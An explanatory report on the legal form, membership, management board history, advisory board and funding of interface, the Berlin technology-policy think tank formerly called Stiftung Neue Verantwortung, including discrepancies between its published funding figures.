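# Leadership and governance of interface, formerly Stiftung Neue Verantwortung

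## Legal form: an association controlled by a few members

interface is a think tank in Berlin that works on technology policy. It began in 2008, in the aftermath of the financial crisis, and until June 2024 it carried the name Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (roughly "New Responsibility Foundation"), or SNV. At first it was a platform where young people from business, government, universities and civil society worked together on subjects as far apart as power grids and European social policy. The turn to technology came in 2015. On its website, in a copy of March 2026, interface lists five programmes: cybersecurity policy, platform regulation, AI governance, the global chip industry, and digital rights and surveillance. Its staff publish papers, brief politicians and speak at parliamentary hearings.

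According to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, five organisations took part in its founding: acatech (the German academy of science and engineering), the union of Germany's academies of sciences, the German sports confederation, the industry federation BDI, and the executive search firm Egon Zehnder International. Lars Zimmermann, Tobias Leipprand and Timo Noetzel were the founders who worked in the day-to-day business. Members control interface, and most of the founding organisations were still listed as members in March 2026.

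### An association that called itself a foundation

interface is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*, or e.V.), as SNV was, even though "Stiftung" is German for "foundation". According to a guide for clubs from the Hessisches Ministerium der Justiz (2023), German courts define an association as a voluntary and lasting union of a larger number of people who pursue a common goal under a common name, with a structure that survives changes in membership.

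A foundation has no members. The successive drafts of Germany's reform of foundation law, compared by Universität Leipzig (2021), define it as a legal person without members, endowed with assets for the lasting pursuit of a purpose fixed by its founder. It comes into existence only when an authority of the federal state where it is based recognises it. The *Stiftungsleitfaden*, a guide to foundations from Saxony's interior ministry (Sächsisches Staatsministerium des Innern, 2024), describes a foundation as consisting only of its assets. Since nobody can vote a foundation's managers out, somebody else has to supervise them. Winkler, in an expert statement to the Bundestag, the German parliament, explains that the founder determines the purpose, the foundation's organs carry it out, and the state's supervisory authority checks that they do and can compel them.

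interface has no foundation authority above it. The people who can call its management to account are, in the first place, its members.

SNV explained on its old website that an association needs no capital and involves little legal cost and bureaucracy, and that it chose the word "Stiftung" ("foundation") to underline that it did not work for profit. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a far larger organisation for political education in the Christian Democratic tradition, is also an association despite its name. Its highest organ is the general assembly of its members. Section 1 of its statutes fixes the name with "e.V." at the end and provides for entry in the register of associations at the Charlottenburg court in Berlin, where interface is also registered.

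### What members can do under the Civil Code

The German Civil Code (*Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch*) contains the rules for associations. The text used here is an extract on the website of the federal returning officer (Bundeswahlleiterin), which includes amendments up to March 2026.

Every association must have a management board (*Vorstand*), which legally represents it. Under section 27, the general meeting of members appoints the board, and the appointment can be revoked at any time, although a dismissed board member keeps any claim to contractual pay. Under section 32, the general meeting also decides everything not assigned to the board or another body. A majority of the votes cast is enough, provided the invitation named the subject. The section sets no minimum attendance, so if three members attend, two can pass a resolution.

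Section 33 requires three quarters of the votes cast to change the statutes, the association's founding rules. Changing the association's purpose requires the consent of every member, and members who do not attend the meeting must consent in writing. Under section 37, a tenth of the members can demand a meeting if they state its purpose and their reasons in writing. If the board does not act, the local court can authorise those members to call the meeting themselves. Without this rule, a board could delay its own dismissal by not calling a meeting.

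An association's statutes can change many of these defaults, though. Section 40 lists the provisions they can change, including the members' right to appoint the board, the rules on meetings and majorities, and the three-quarters rule. Section 37 itself allows a fraction other than a tenth. In his lecture slides on association law, Fest (2026) notes that most lawyers accept a higher fraction, but that it must stay below half of the members, or the protection would be worthless.

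The power of dismissal is harder to remove, because the sentence that makes a board appointment revocable is not on the list in section 40. At most, the statutes can restrict dismissal to cases with an important reason, such as a gross breach of duty or an inability to manage the association properly.

The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's statutes give an idea of how far such changes go in practice. It takes a third of the members to call an extraordinary meeting. Half of the members must be present for a quorum, but a second meeting with the same agenda is valid whatever the attendance. The board of directors appoints up to three of its own members. It also makes the first decision on who may join, which the assembly then confirms. The Civil Code leaves admission to the statutes, which can therefore give a board influence over who elects it.

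Much therefore depends on interface's own statutes. It refers to them as its "bylaws" but does not reproduce them on its pages about its structure, finances or legal details. Anyone may still inspect them, because section 79 of the Code gives the public access to the documents that an association has filed. interface's *Legal Notice* gives the association's number at the Charlottenburg court as VR 27918 B.

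The information interface publishes is compatible with the defaults but does not prove that they apply. Interface describes its members and managing board as jointly responsible for its "operative and strategic development", and it used almost the same wording when it was called Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV). It may once have had another organ. According to SNV's account of its history, an "executive committee" adopted the managing board's proposal in 2015 to concentrate on technology. That committee may have had powers over the board, or the term may be a loose translation of the name of a body with a more modest role. The March 2026 page lists no such committee, only the members, a board whose single member is Anna Wohlfarth, and an advisory board without stated powers.

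### Nine members, then seven

The March 2026 copy of the website has nine names under "Members". Five are organisations:

- acatech
- Deekeling Arndt Advisors, a communications consultancy
- Deutscher Olympischer Sportbund, the umbrella organisation of German sport
- Egon Zehnder International
- Union der deutschen Akademien der Wissenschaften, the union of academies

The other four are individuals, all with Berlin as their place: Stephan Balzer, Albrecht von Breitenbuch, Hans-Georg Oelmann and Niko Waesche.

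The nine members include all five founding organisations except the industry federation. The membership looks more like a legacy of the cross-sector platform of 2008 than a group assembled to oversee a technology think tank. None of the nine appears among the funders that interface lists for 2024, and the lobby register shows membership fees of zero euros for 2024 and 2025.

That register is the Bundestag's public record of organisations that try to influence federal politics, and its count is lower. According to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) of 29 June, interface had seven members on 22 June 2026, of whom four were individuals and three were organisations. An earlier version of the entry, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) of 14 April, gave a count from 27 June 2024 of four individuals and five organisations, which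 matches the website list. The number of organisations therefore fell by two. Neither entry includes names, so we can't tell from them which organisations left or whether the four individuals are the same people.

An association should have at least seven members to enter the register under section 56 of the Code, and interface has exactly seven. A later drop below seven has no legal consequence unless fewer than three members remain, in which case the court must withdraw the association's legal capacity. For that to happen, interface would have to lose five more members.

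With seven members, the default rules give very small numbers. The table assumes that each member has one vote and that all seven vote.

| Decision | Default rule | Members needed, out of seven | What the statutes may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appoint the board | Majority of votes cast (sections 27 and 32) | 4 | The appointing body and the majority |
| Dismiss the board | Majority of votes cast, at any time (sections 27 and 32) | 4 | The majority; they may also require an important reason |
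| Change the statutes | Three quarters of votes cast (section 33) | 6 | The majority |
| Change the purpose | Consent of all members (section 33) | 7 | The majority |
| Dissolve the association | Three quarters of votes cast (section 41) | 6 | The majority |
| Demand a general meeting | One tenth of members (section 37) | 1 | The fraction, below one half |

Changing the statutes requires a three-quarters majority, or six of the seven members, so two members who vote against can block any change. A tenth of the members can demand a meeting, which with seven members means that any one of them can. Under the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's threshold of a third, it would take three.

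The departure of two organisations also shifted the majority from organisations to individuals. In June 2024 the five organisations held five of nine votes and could have elected a board without the individuals. Two years later the four individuals held four of seven. Under the default rules, these four private individuals could now choose the management of interface, which spent about 1.7 million euros on personnel in 2025, according to its accounts, the *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. Nothing suggests that either group votes as a bloc or that this was a takeover.

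Under these rules, the board could not change the association's name alone in 2024. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (2024) announced on 31 January of that year that it would become interface "in a few months", chiefly because it wanted a name that people outside Germany could pronounce. An association's statutes must contain its name (section 57), so a new name requires a change to the statutes, which needs three quarters of the votes cast and takes effect only on entry in the register of associations (section 71). If all nine members of June 2024 had voted, seven would have had to agree.

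### Charitable status

interface has charitable status (*Gemeinnützigkeit*): the tax office recognises that it serves the public benefit and exempts it from corporate income tax. interface's *Financial Transparency* page dates the latest confirmation to 6 June 2024, when Berlin's tax office for corporations issued a notice of exemption covering the years up to 2022. The legal basis is section 5 of the Corporation Tax Act.

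The status depends on the purposes in the statutes, which interface summarises as the promotion of science and research, of democracy, and of civic engagement and political education. Technology appears in the summary only in the association's name. If the statutes were equally broad in 2015, SNV could have changed from a platform for young professionals into a technology think tank without amending its legal purpose, and so without needing the consent of every member.

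Despite the exemption, the 2025 accounts show 458 euros of tax on income, after 9,132 euros the year before. interface also earns fees, which probably explains the tax, since a charity's commercial side business is taxable under German law.

Charitable status also limits how members can benefit financially. The association had equity of about 875,000 euros at the end of 2025, but members own no share of it. Members of charitable associations usually receive no part of any surplus and have no claim on the assets when they leave. If the association dissolves, its assets go to other charitable bodies. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's statutes, for example, contain these rules and name two church welfare organisations as the recipients.

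### What the two registers make public

The register of associations shows the name and seat, the date of the statutes, and the members of the board with their power to represent the association. The board must report every change to its membership or the statutes and attach a copy of the document or resolution behind it. The Charlottenburg file should therefore contain the resolution that replaced the name SNV and records of who appointed the present board. Foundations were less open for a long time. In a bill on foundation law, the federal government conceded that the states' lists of foundations were less transparent than the register of associations.

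The lobby register has had an entry for interface since March 2022. The June 2026 version names Wohlfarth as the person entitled to represent the association and lists five staff members who lobby on its behalf. It puts spending on lobbying in 2025 at between 30,001 and 40,000 euros. It lists nine legislative or regulatory matters on which interface took a position, with the papers it sent and the ministries or members of parliament who received them. The entry also gives interface's public grants, largest donors and annual accounts.

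interface chooses to publish its current members' names on its website. The Code does not require an association to publish them, although the court can ask the board to certify how many members there are (section 72). The lobby register gives only the totals. In March 2026, the website still listed the nine members of 2024.

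## The management board from 2008 to 2026

The members appoint the management board, which runs the organisation from day to day. It hires staff, signs contracts and deals with courts and public authorities. The board can consist of one person, but if there are more, section 26 of the Civil Code requires a majority of them (both, on a board of two) to act together to bind the association, unless the statutes provide otherwise.

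In English, SNV called its management board the "executive board", "managing board" or "management board" at different times. Profiles of its leaders use "Co-Director" or "CEO", which are not titles in German association law. interface now uses "Executive Director" for its only board member, Anna Wohlfarth, who joined the board in 2012 and has led the organisation alone twice.

| Period | Board members | Still uncertain |
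|---|---|---|
| 2008 to 2012 | Lars Zimmermann (spokesman), Tobias Leipprand | Their exact dates; whether Timo Noetzel had a seat |
| 2012 to end of 2014 | Wohlfarth, alongside founders | When each founder left |
| End of 2014 to 2016 | Wohlfarth | The day of the handover |
| 2016 to end of 2022 | Wohlfarth, Stefan Heumann | The month in which Heumann joined |
| 2023 to June 2026 | Wohlfarth | Whether anyone else served briefly before May 2024 |

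### The founders and their fellows

Lars Zimmermann was a founder of SNV and the spokesman of its board, according to a profile from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. Tobias Leipprand, a former McKinsey consultant, also sat on the board. Quadriga Hochschule's *Dr. Tobias Leipprand* describes him as responsible for projects on sustainability and the future of the city. He also set up a development programme at SNV for more than 100 executives, according to *CEO at LEAD Academy*, a profile from the business school WHU.

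The third founder, Timo Noetzel, likely had a board seat, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung names all three founders as the founding members in its "operative business" from 2008 to 2014. 1E9's speaker profile *Lars Zimmermann* lists Zimmermann as founder and CEO from 2006, two years before SNV's own founding date. Preparations may have begun that early, but 2008 is the safer date for the association itself.

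The organisation these men ran had little in common with today's interface. It worked through a programme of Fellows and Associates, young experts who joined a research project for a limited time. Each project team consisted of a Fellow, who led it, and a group of Associates, whom SNV chose for their subject knowledge or practical experience. The teams published their ideas and presented them at events.

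interface's *Zehn Thesen für eine politische Partei mit Zukunft* (2010), a ten-page policy brief from SNV's early years, is a typical product. One Fellow, Knut Bergmann, and nine Associates of the 2009/2010 intake wrote it. They proposed ways for political parties to win active members again, such as trial memberships, a mentor for every new member and online branches for people who move often. A note at the end makes clear that the brief gives the personal views of its authors and not necessarily those of SNV.

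The next intake of Associates, for 2010–2011, could apply for a project on private wealth. In its call for applications, *Neue Vermögenskultur*, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung asked what would move rich citizens to use their money for the common good beyond paying taxes. It sought theologians, lawyers, psychologists and economists from places as different as family offices, federal ministries, charities and newspapers.

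Under this model the board mostly had to choose subjects, recruit people and bring them together. It did not need an institutional position on any subject, and the experts left when their project ended. The model suited an organisation that wanted to train future leaders, but it was less suited to policy advice, because a ministry with a follow-up question a year later would have found the team gone.

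Both confirmed board members went on to related work. Leipprand ran LEAD, a leadership training organization that Quadriga Hochschule calls the "Mercator Capacity Building Center for Leadership & Advocacy". Zimmermann moved into technology consulting at the publisher Axel Springer, then into investment in technology for governments, and later co-founded GovTech Campus Deutschland, where federal and state governments develop digital tools with technology companies.

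### Wohlfarth alone, and the rebuilding of SNV

Anna Wohlfarth studied languages, economics and cultural studies in Passau and political science in Toulouse, and took a master's degree in European public affairs in Maastricht. According to her interface biography, she then worked for the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce in Brussels, the Federal Agency for Civic Education in Bonn and the Bertelsmann Foundation. She joined SNV's board in 2012 and "was in charge of its reorganization" into a think tank on the social and political effects of technology.

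Anna Wohlfarth became SNV's sole head at the end of 2014. The trade magazine *Politik & Kommunikation* reported this under the headline "Wohlfarth übernimmt alleinige Leitung der snv" ("Wohlfarth takes over sole leadership of snv"). The timing fits SNV's own history, in which the founders' operative period ends in 2014. Her biography on interface's website in March 2026 doesn't mention the change. Its text is identical to that of *Anna Wohlfarth*, her page on Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's old site, and the only date it gives is 2012.

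If the handover left Wohlfarth as the only board member in 2015, the managing board's proposal to concentrate on technology was hers. That would support her biography's claim about the reorganisation, for which the organisation is otherwise the only source.

The organisation has given two dates for the change. Its history dates the decision to 2015, but when Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV) announced its new name in January 2024, it wrote that its team had been building an independent think tank since 2014. The two dates can both be right, since SNV already had a digital policy programme before 2015 and its history describes the success of its technology projects as the background to the decision.

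In the rebuilding, SNV replaced temporary teams with permanent employees. By about 2016, it had 17 staff, 14 of them working on policy content, and an annual budget of 1.2 million euros. It called its new method "collaborative problem solving". Staff began with a "research sprint", a quick analysis of a problem with first sketches of a solution, rather than a long study. They then put the sketches to outside experts in repeated rounds of "radical testing", so they could drop or rework weak ideas early.

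Those outside experts came from civil society, universities, business and public administration, roughly the same sectors that had supplied the Fellows. SNV kept its old network, but people from these sectors now criticised drafts by SNV's own specialists instead of writing the papers themselves.

This changed the board's job. It had become the permanent employer of a specialist staff and had to raise the money for their salaries every year. SNV's reputation also depended much more on its own work, because it could no longer treat a paper as just the opinion of visiting authors.

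### Stefan Heumann and the two-person board

Stefan Heumann, a political scientist with a doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania, joined SNV in 2013. He had been an assistant professor at the University of Northern Colorado and coordinated public affairs at the US consulate general in Hamburg. At SNV he and Ben Scott built the European Digital Agenda programme. Heumann directed it until March 2016, according to Startupnight's 2018 speaker profile *Dr. Stefan Heumann*, and then joined the management board.

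The profile doesn't give the exact date of his appointment but seems to place it in spring 2016. He was appointed by January 2018 at the latest, because *Stefan Heumann* (Mozes, 2018), on the website of the University of Haifa's law faculty, already introduces him as Co-Director. The register of associations should have the exact date.

Heumann and Wohlfarth have both received credit for making SNV a technology think tank. Stiftung Mercator's *Stefan Heumann leitet künftig die neue Agora Digitale Transformation* (2022), a press release from a large private foundation in Essen, credits Heumann with building SNV into a leading European think tank on digital policy. According to interface, Wohlfarth led the reorganisation. Each organisation had a reason to praise its own leader. The dates suggest that Heumann's programme gave SNV its focus from 2013, and that Wohlfarth, who was on the board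 when Heumann was not, reorganised the institution around it. Heumann's later work as co-director made SNV better known.

In 2016 he and Scott started the Transatlantic Cyber Forum, which brought German and American security experts together on government hacking, election protection and technical tools for overseeing intelligence agencies. From 2014 to 2016 he also belonged to a working group on online privacy and transparency within the Freedom Online Coalition, an alliance of governments. German and international newspapers published his opinion pieces.

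Heumann's most prominent public role was as an outside expert on the Bundestag's commission of inquiry (*Enquete-Kommission*) on artificial intelligence, in the parliamentary term that ended in 2021. Such commissions bring members of parliament and outside experts together to study a long-term question and make recommendations. One of SNV's two legal representatives was therefore advising parliament on a subject that SNV's staff also worked on.

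Heumann also sat on acatech's advisory board for technology policy assessment, according to *Stefan Heumann*, a profile from the American-German Institute. Since acatech was a member of the association, he was advising an organisation that could vote on who sat on the management board. Nothing suggests that this caused a problem, but the board had close ties to those who could dismiss it.

Heumann's writing as co-director shows his growing interest in government reform. In March 2021, a few months before a federal election, he argued in *Scheinlösung Digitalministerium* (Heumann, 2021) that a new ministry for digital affairs would be a sham solution. The pandemic had exposed how far Germany lagged in online teaching, digital public services and broadband, and the government had failed to keep the promises it had been making on these matters since its "Digital Agenda" of 2014. He proposed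 a far-reaching reform of government and administration instead.

### Heumann's move to Agora Digitale Transformation

On 6 October 2022, Stiftung Mercator announced that Heumann would leave SNV's board to run Agora Digitale Transformation from 1 January 2023. Mercator had founded the new think tank as a charitable limited company and promised it an initial 8.6 million euros over five years. That is about 1.7 million a year, well above SNV's total budget in 2016.

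Mercator modelled the new Agora on two think tanks it had already set up, for energy and for transport. In each, analysts work closely with a council of people from politics, administration, business, research and civil society to find out where compromise is possible. After about 100 conversations to prepare the new Agora, Mercator's staff concluded that knowledge about digital policy did not reach the right people and that Germany and Europe lacked an overall strategy. Heumann was to concentrate on the structures and skills government needs for digital change, which continued the argument of his 2021 paper.

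The move was somewhat awkward for SNV because Mercator, one of its funders, had hired Heumann, one of SNV's two leaders and its best-known representative, for a new, better-funded organisation in the same policy field. Leipprand had earlier made a similar move, to a centre that carried Mercator's name. The parting still looks friendly, since Mercator said the Agora would work closely with existing organisations and Heumann kept a link to SNV through a seat on its advisory board.

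Wohlfarth stayed on the board after Heumann left. The Bundestag's lobby register entry of 13 July 2023 lists her as a member of the board, entitled to represent SNV. The earliest full list of the board after Heumann's departure, in a May 2024 copy of SNV's page on its governing bodies, includes only her. A second member could have joined and left in the sixteen months between Heumann's departure and that copy, though there is no evidence of one.

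### A new name under the same leadership

SNV's leadership did not change when it became interface in June 2024. Wohlfarth was the only board member listed in May 2024 and in an April 2025 copy of interface's legal notice, though her title had changed from "Member of the Management Board" to "Executive Director". The association also kept its lobby register number, R003722, and its entry now includes the old name in brackets.

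SNV announced its new name thirteen months after Heumann left and adopted it about four months later, but outdated sources obscure this gap. The online encyclopedia entry on interface still listed Wohlfarth and Heumann together as the board in November 2026, almost four years after Heumann's departure. Old speaker profiles also describe him in the present tense as SNV's co-director. Readers who compare these with interface's current website see two leaders under the old name and one under the new, and may wrongly assume that a new leader came with the new name.

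SNV said it changed its name because the old one was hard to pronounce and because it wanted to become "a fully-fledged European Think Tank". Its experts had increasingly worked across borders on AI, platforms, cybersecurity, surveillance and semiconductors. In its German statement, interface added that it planned to recruit experts from neighbouring countries and advise policymakers across Europe, while continuing to work on German digital policy.

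When the change took effect, interface (2024) repeated the January announcement almost unchanged. None of these statements mentions new leadership, or that the old name made people think the organisation was a foundation. The new name, in full "interface – Tech analysis and policy ideas for Europe e.V.", also removes that confusion.

The latest known version of interface's entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, dated 29 June 2026, still lists Wohlfarth as the person entitled to represent the organisation.

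### One leader or two

A board of one has an advantage for the members, who know who is responsible for every contract, appointment and deficit and can settle the matter by dismissing that person. With two people in charge, each can blame the other. A board of two can also deadlock, because under the Code's default rules it decides by majority, so either person can block a decision.

The same rule is also a safeguard. If SNV's statutes followed the default between 2016 and 2022, neither Wohlfarth nor Heumann could commit the association, for example to a large contract, without the other's agreement. A sole board member has no such check within the board. She also prepares most of what the members learn about the organisation, which matters when the members are a few private individuals and bodies occupied mainly with other work. A second board member could tell them if something was going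 wrong.

Heumann's departure showed another benefit of having two board members. He started his new job less than three months after the announcement, but SNV always had a legal representative because a colleague with ten years on the board remained. If Wohlfarth left suddenly, nobody would remain on the board to take over. The members would have to appoint a successor, and until they did, the local court could appoint a temporary board member in urgent cases under section 29 of the Civil Code. interface lists Sven Herpig, its head of cybersecurity policy, as "Advisor to the Executive Director", but that title gives him no power to act for the association.

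SNV's history gives some support to having a single leader. Wohlfarth was probably its sole head when it made its largest change, in 2015, and again when it took on a European role and a new name. But the organisation has grown, and in 2025 it spent more on personnel alone than its entire 2016 budget. More jobs and grants now depend on one person than during her first period as sole head.

Adding a second board member may not require new rules. Statutes normally set out how an association forms its board, and this association's board has had one member at some times and two at others within a decade. Unless the association amended its statutes each time the number changed, they must already allow both.

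## The advisory board and independence from funders

Only the members can dismiss Wohlfarth, but interface's expert advisers and the organisations that fund it may also influence what she does. Some institutions are represented in both groups.

### The committee before the advisory board

A supervisory body can appoint, control or dismiss the management board, whereas an advisory board gives opinions, which the management can ignore unless the statutes say otherwise. SNV may once have had a supervisory body. An older Wikipedia text describes a 19-member committee that appointed and controlled the management board and was chaired by Michael Vassiliadis, the head of the mining, chemicals and energy union IG BCE. No known SNV document confirms the committee's size, chair or powers.

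The closest thing to confirmation is that an "executive committee" adopted the plan to concentrate on technology in 2015. A body that could accept or refuse management's strategy probably did more than advise. But SNV's history doesn't mention any power to hire or fire the managers who proposed it.

By May 2024, the committee no longer appeared in SNV's published structure, which listed only a management board, an advisory board and members. The successive versions of the statutes in the Charlottenburg register should show what the committee was called, what powers it had and when it ended. If it did appoint the management board, that power probably passed to the members.

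### Ten advisers with no published powers

In May 2024 the advisory board was "currently being reconstituted", according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. By March 2026 interface listed ten people:

| Adviser | Affiliation on interface's list | What the organisation is |
|---|---|---|
| Christian Bär | DATEV | Software company serving tax advisers |
| Joana Breidenbach | betterplace lab | Non-profit lab for digital social projects |
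| Dietmar Harhoff | Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition | Research institute |
| Stefan Heumann | None | – |
| Jeanette Hofmann | WZB Berlin Social Science Center | Research institute |
| Julia Kloiber | Superrr Lab | Non-profit working on digital policy |
| Klaus Landefeld | eco | Trade association of the internet industry |
| Christina Lang | DigitalService4Germany | The federal government's software developer |
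| Wolfgang Rohe | Stiftung Mercator | Foundation that funds interface |
| Ben Scott | Luminate | Philanthropic organisation that funds interface |

The list of advisers does not include their powers, terms of office or rules on conflicts of interest. Unless the statutes give them the power, the advisers cannot block a decision or remove Wohlfarth. Without such powers, a funder's representative on the board has no vote to misuse, but the advisers also cannot stop Wohlfarth from giving in to a funder.

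Two of the ten, Heumann and Scott, are her former colleagues, and Heumann left SNV for Mercator's new think tank. Both know the organisation well but are not really outsiders.

### Figures that do not match

interface bases its claim to independence on having many funders and on giving them no influence over content. It also says that it takes no money from companies directly affected by its work, and that no company's donation may exceed five percent of its budget. The funding figures for 2024 allow a test of these claims, but they come in several versions.

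On its transparency page, interface gives a summary of its income and an itemised list of funders, with amounts rounded to thousands. The Bundestag's lobby register gives ranges for donations and public grants.

| 2024, in euros | Itemised list | Income summary | Lobby register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations and companies | 2,022,000 | 1,370,565 | 1,370,001–1,380,000 |
| Public grants | 456,000 | 350,071 | 340,002–360,000 |
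| Fees and other income | 247,000 | 135,571 | Not given |
| Total | 2,725,000 | 1,856,207 | Not given |

The summary matches the register, but the itemised list is about 869,000 euros higher. The annual accounts of interface give a different total for 2024, about 2.33 million euros in revenue and other operating income, and show a small surplus. Spending was 2.31 million euros, so the income in the summary would have left a deficit of about 456,000 euros.

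Timing probably explains part of this. Foundations often pay for several years at once, and interface records some unspent money as a liability. At the end of 2024 it held 1.23 million euros in donations repayable under certain conditions, plus 366,000 euros in other unspent donations. Perhaps the summary and the register show the money interface received during the year, while the accounts show the money it used. The gap between the summary and the accounts, about 472,000 euros, almost equals the 471,000-euro core grant from the US-based Hewlett Foundation, which may have arrived before 2024. But this is a guess, and it does not explain why the itemised list is also about 397,000 euros higher than the accounts.

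Stiftung Mercator's share of the funding depends heavily on which set of figures is used. It gave 15 percent of the money from foundations and companies according to the itemised list, but 42 or 43 percent of donations according to the register. A percentage only makes sense if the contribution and the total come from the same set.

### Many funders, but a few large ones

interface counts 27 funders for 2024. Ten of them were clients who paid fees, which leaves 17 that gave grants or donations. The five largest funders provided 67 percent of the itemised total:

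- the Hewlett Foundation, listed together with an unnamed "Consortium", with 606,000 euros
- Luminate, with 350,000
- the Federal Government Commissioner for Culture and the Media, with 346,000
- Stiftung Mercator, with 305,000
- Coefficient Giving, a US grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, with 219,000

By this count, no funder provided close to half of the money, and interface could have lost any one of them and kept operating, though with cuts.

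The register suggests much greater dependence on Mercator. For 2025, the Deutscher Bundestag entry puts Mercator's donations at between 890,001 and 900,000 euros out of at most 1.62 million, or about 55 percent. The Carl Zeiss Stiftung, a German science foundation, gave about 16 percent, for work on skilled workers in AI. All other donors together gave less than 30 percent.

A single year's figures may overstate Mercator's importance if other foundations paid their multi-year grants earlier. The register should list every donor that gives more than 10,000 euros and more than a tenth of the total, but it lists neither Hewlett nor Luminate for 2024 or 2025. On the itemised list, each accounts for well over a tenth of the 2024 total. Either their money arrived in other years or interface reported it differently.

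The number of supporters also seems to be falling. interface's *Engage*, a page thanking supporters, names ten for 2026, without amounts:

- the foundations Carl Zeiss Stiftung, Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, Luminate, Stiftung Mercator, the Hewlett Foundation, Korea Foundation and Heinrich Böll Stiftung
- the German Foreign Office
- the companies HiSolutions and Siemens

Coefficient Giving, the Robert Bosch Stiftung, Datev Stiftung Zukunft and the Evonik Stiftung are missing. In 2024 these four gave 404,000 euros in unrestricted funding, almost a third of the unrestricted funding on the itemised list. The Heinrich Böll Stiftung, which is close to the Green party, is new. The Christian Democratic Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung paid interface 33,000 euros in fees in 2024, so neither foundation's payment is good evidence of a party tie.

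Reserves give interface some protection. Its equity at the end of 2025 was about 875,000 euros, slightly less than Mercator's donations that year, so spending all of it would replace those donations for almost a year. It had 2.27 million euros in the bank, but also 1.29 million in donations that it might have to repay. Its accounts don't include the repayment conditions. Such conditions normally ensure that a grantee spends the money as agreed, but they also give the funder a claim it can enforce.

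### What funders can influence

Under its policy of editorial independence, interface allows funders no influence over its topics, methods, proposals or public positions. Unrestricted money best supports this independence because interface can spend it on any subject. It came to 1.25 million euros in 2024, or 46 percent of the itemised total. Another 32 percent was "restricted" and 22 percent "designated", a category that interface does not define.

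The promise about topics is too strong. Funders pay for specific subjects. The Foreign Office, for example, finances work on turning United Nations norms for state behaviour in cyberspace into national policy, and a project on China's cyber operations. In 2022, according to the Deutscher Bundestag register entry of July 2023, a Dutch ministry paid SNV between 90,001 and 100,000 euros to analyse the global chip supply chain and Europe's place in it. The organisation may have proposed all of these projects itself, but a proposal without a funder rarely becomes a project, so funders help decide which subjects interface can afford to study.

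The available evidence suggests that funders do not determine interface's conclusions. In October 2025, interface argued in a paper sent to members of parliament that Germany had wasted the chance for harmonised rules with the government's bill to implement NIS-2, the EU's cybersecurity directive. That year, the federal government gave interface between 260,001 and 270,000 euros. This is limited evidence of independence, though, because the money came from the Foreign Office, not the Interior Ministry, which produced the bill.

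In a paper sent to the Foreign Office in March 2026, interface urged the EU to use the start of a new UN mechanism on cybersecurity to connect UN and EU rules. This case is closer to a real conflict, because the ministry also paid for interface's research in that field. But a foreign ministry is unlikely to object to such advice, so it remains unclear whether interface would contradict a funder on the funder's own subject.

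### Company money and its exceptions

interface's rule on affected companies comes in two strengths. In its general description of itself, interface says that it does not accept their money. On the transparency page the sentence begins with "Generally", which leaves room for exceptions. Neither version defines "directly affected".

Two companies donated in 2024. Siemens gave 25,000 euros for core funding, and HiSolutions, an IT security consultancy, gave 10,000 euros. Stricter security law affects Siemens' duties as a maker of industrial control systems and software, and it affects the market for HiSolutions' services. A strict reading of "directly affected" would exclude both companies. If the phrase covers only companies whose own products or conduct a paper examines, both donations may be acceptable.

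The five percent cap is easy to meet. Measured against the itemised total, it would allow about 136,000 euros per donation, and Siemens gave less than one percent of that total. The cap applies to each donation separately, so several companies could together give far more than five percent, but in 2024 all corporate donations combined made up about 1.3 percent of income, according to the income summary.

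The rules on donations do not cover other commercial money. Two consultancies, GOPA and Rhodium, paid 86,000 euros in fees for work on chips, more than twice what companies donated. A client who buys a study gets something specific in return, so the relationship is clearer than with a gift. Still, these fees brought company money into a single programme.

Company-linked foundations count as charitable donors. Datev Stiftung Zukunft, the Evonik Stiftung, the Robert Bosch Stiftung and the Carl Zeiss Stiftung together gave 217,000 euros, about 11 percent of the itemised foundation money. The Carl Zeiss Stiftung owns the optics company Zeiss, which supplies makers of chip production machines, and interface has a programme on the chip industry. The foundation's grant was for AI research, and a charitable foundation has its own purposes. But a rule based only on the donor's legal form will miss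 such connections.

The HiSolutions donation is harder to square with the rules. interface states that it does not fund individual projects with corporate money, yet it assigned these 10,000 euros to cybersecurity policy, the field in which HiSolutions does business. It gives no explanation on the transparency page. There are at least three possible ones:

- Cybersecurity policy is a whole programme, so the money may not have gone to an individual project.
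- The donation is "designated". In British charity accounting, that word describes unrestricted money that the charity itself has set aside for a purpose. HiSolutions may therefore have attached no condition. interface also calls Mercator's grants "designated", however, and the lobby register ties those to particular programmes and projects.
- interface may not have booked the payment as a donation. The summary shows corporate donations of 25,000 euros and the list 35,000, and the difference is exactly HiSolutions' 10,000.

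If the first explanation is right, the payment would comply with the wording of the rule but do little for its purpose, since a company would still be paying for work in its own field. The sum is too small to make the programme dependent on HiSolutions, as the programme received 135,000 euros from Hewlett and 110,000 from the Foreign Office in the same year.

### Seats and money

Luminate, Stiftung Mercator and Datev Stiftung Zukunft gave interface 715,000 euros in 2024, or 36 percent of the 1.987 million euros in foundation funding that it itemised. The March 2026 advisory board includes people listed under Luminate, Mercator and DATEV. Some of these links between funders and the board are weaker than the large apparent overlap suggests.

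The link between the advisory board and a funder is weakest for DATEV. interface lists Christian Bär under the company, but the 60,000 euros came from the foundation named after it, and nothing shows that he represents the foundation. Without DATEV, the share falls to 33 percent.

Wolfgang Rohe's affiliation was probably out of date by March 2026. Stiftung Mercator (2025) announced in June 2025 that Rohe, its executive director since 2014, would leave because of his age and that Lars Grotewold would succeed him on 1 January 2026. Rohe may have stayed on interface's board in a personal capacity. Excluding him from the calculation too would leave only Luminate's 350,000 euros, or 18 percent.

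The calculation also compares 2024 funding with the 2026 board. SNV was still rebuilding the board in May 2024, and interface has not published when each adviser joined, so some of the grants may predate the advisers' appointments. The overlap could have been more serious in 2025, when Rohe still led Mercator and the foundation provided more than half of the donations in the register. If he had already joined the board, the head of interface's largest donor was also one of its advisers.

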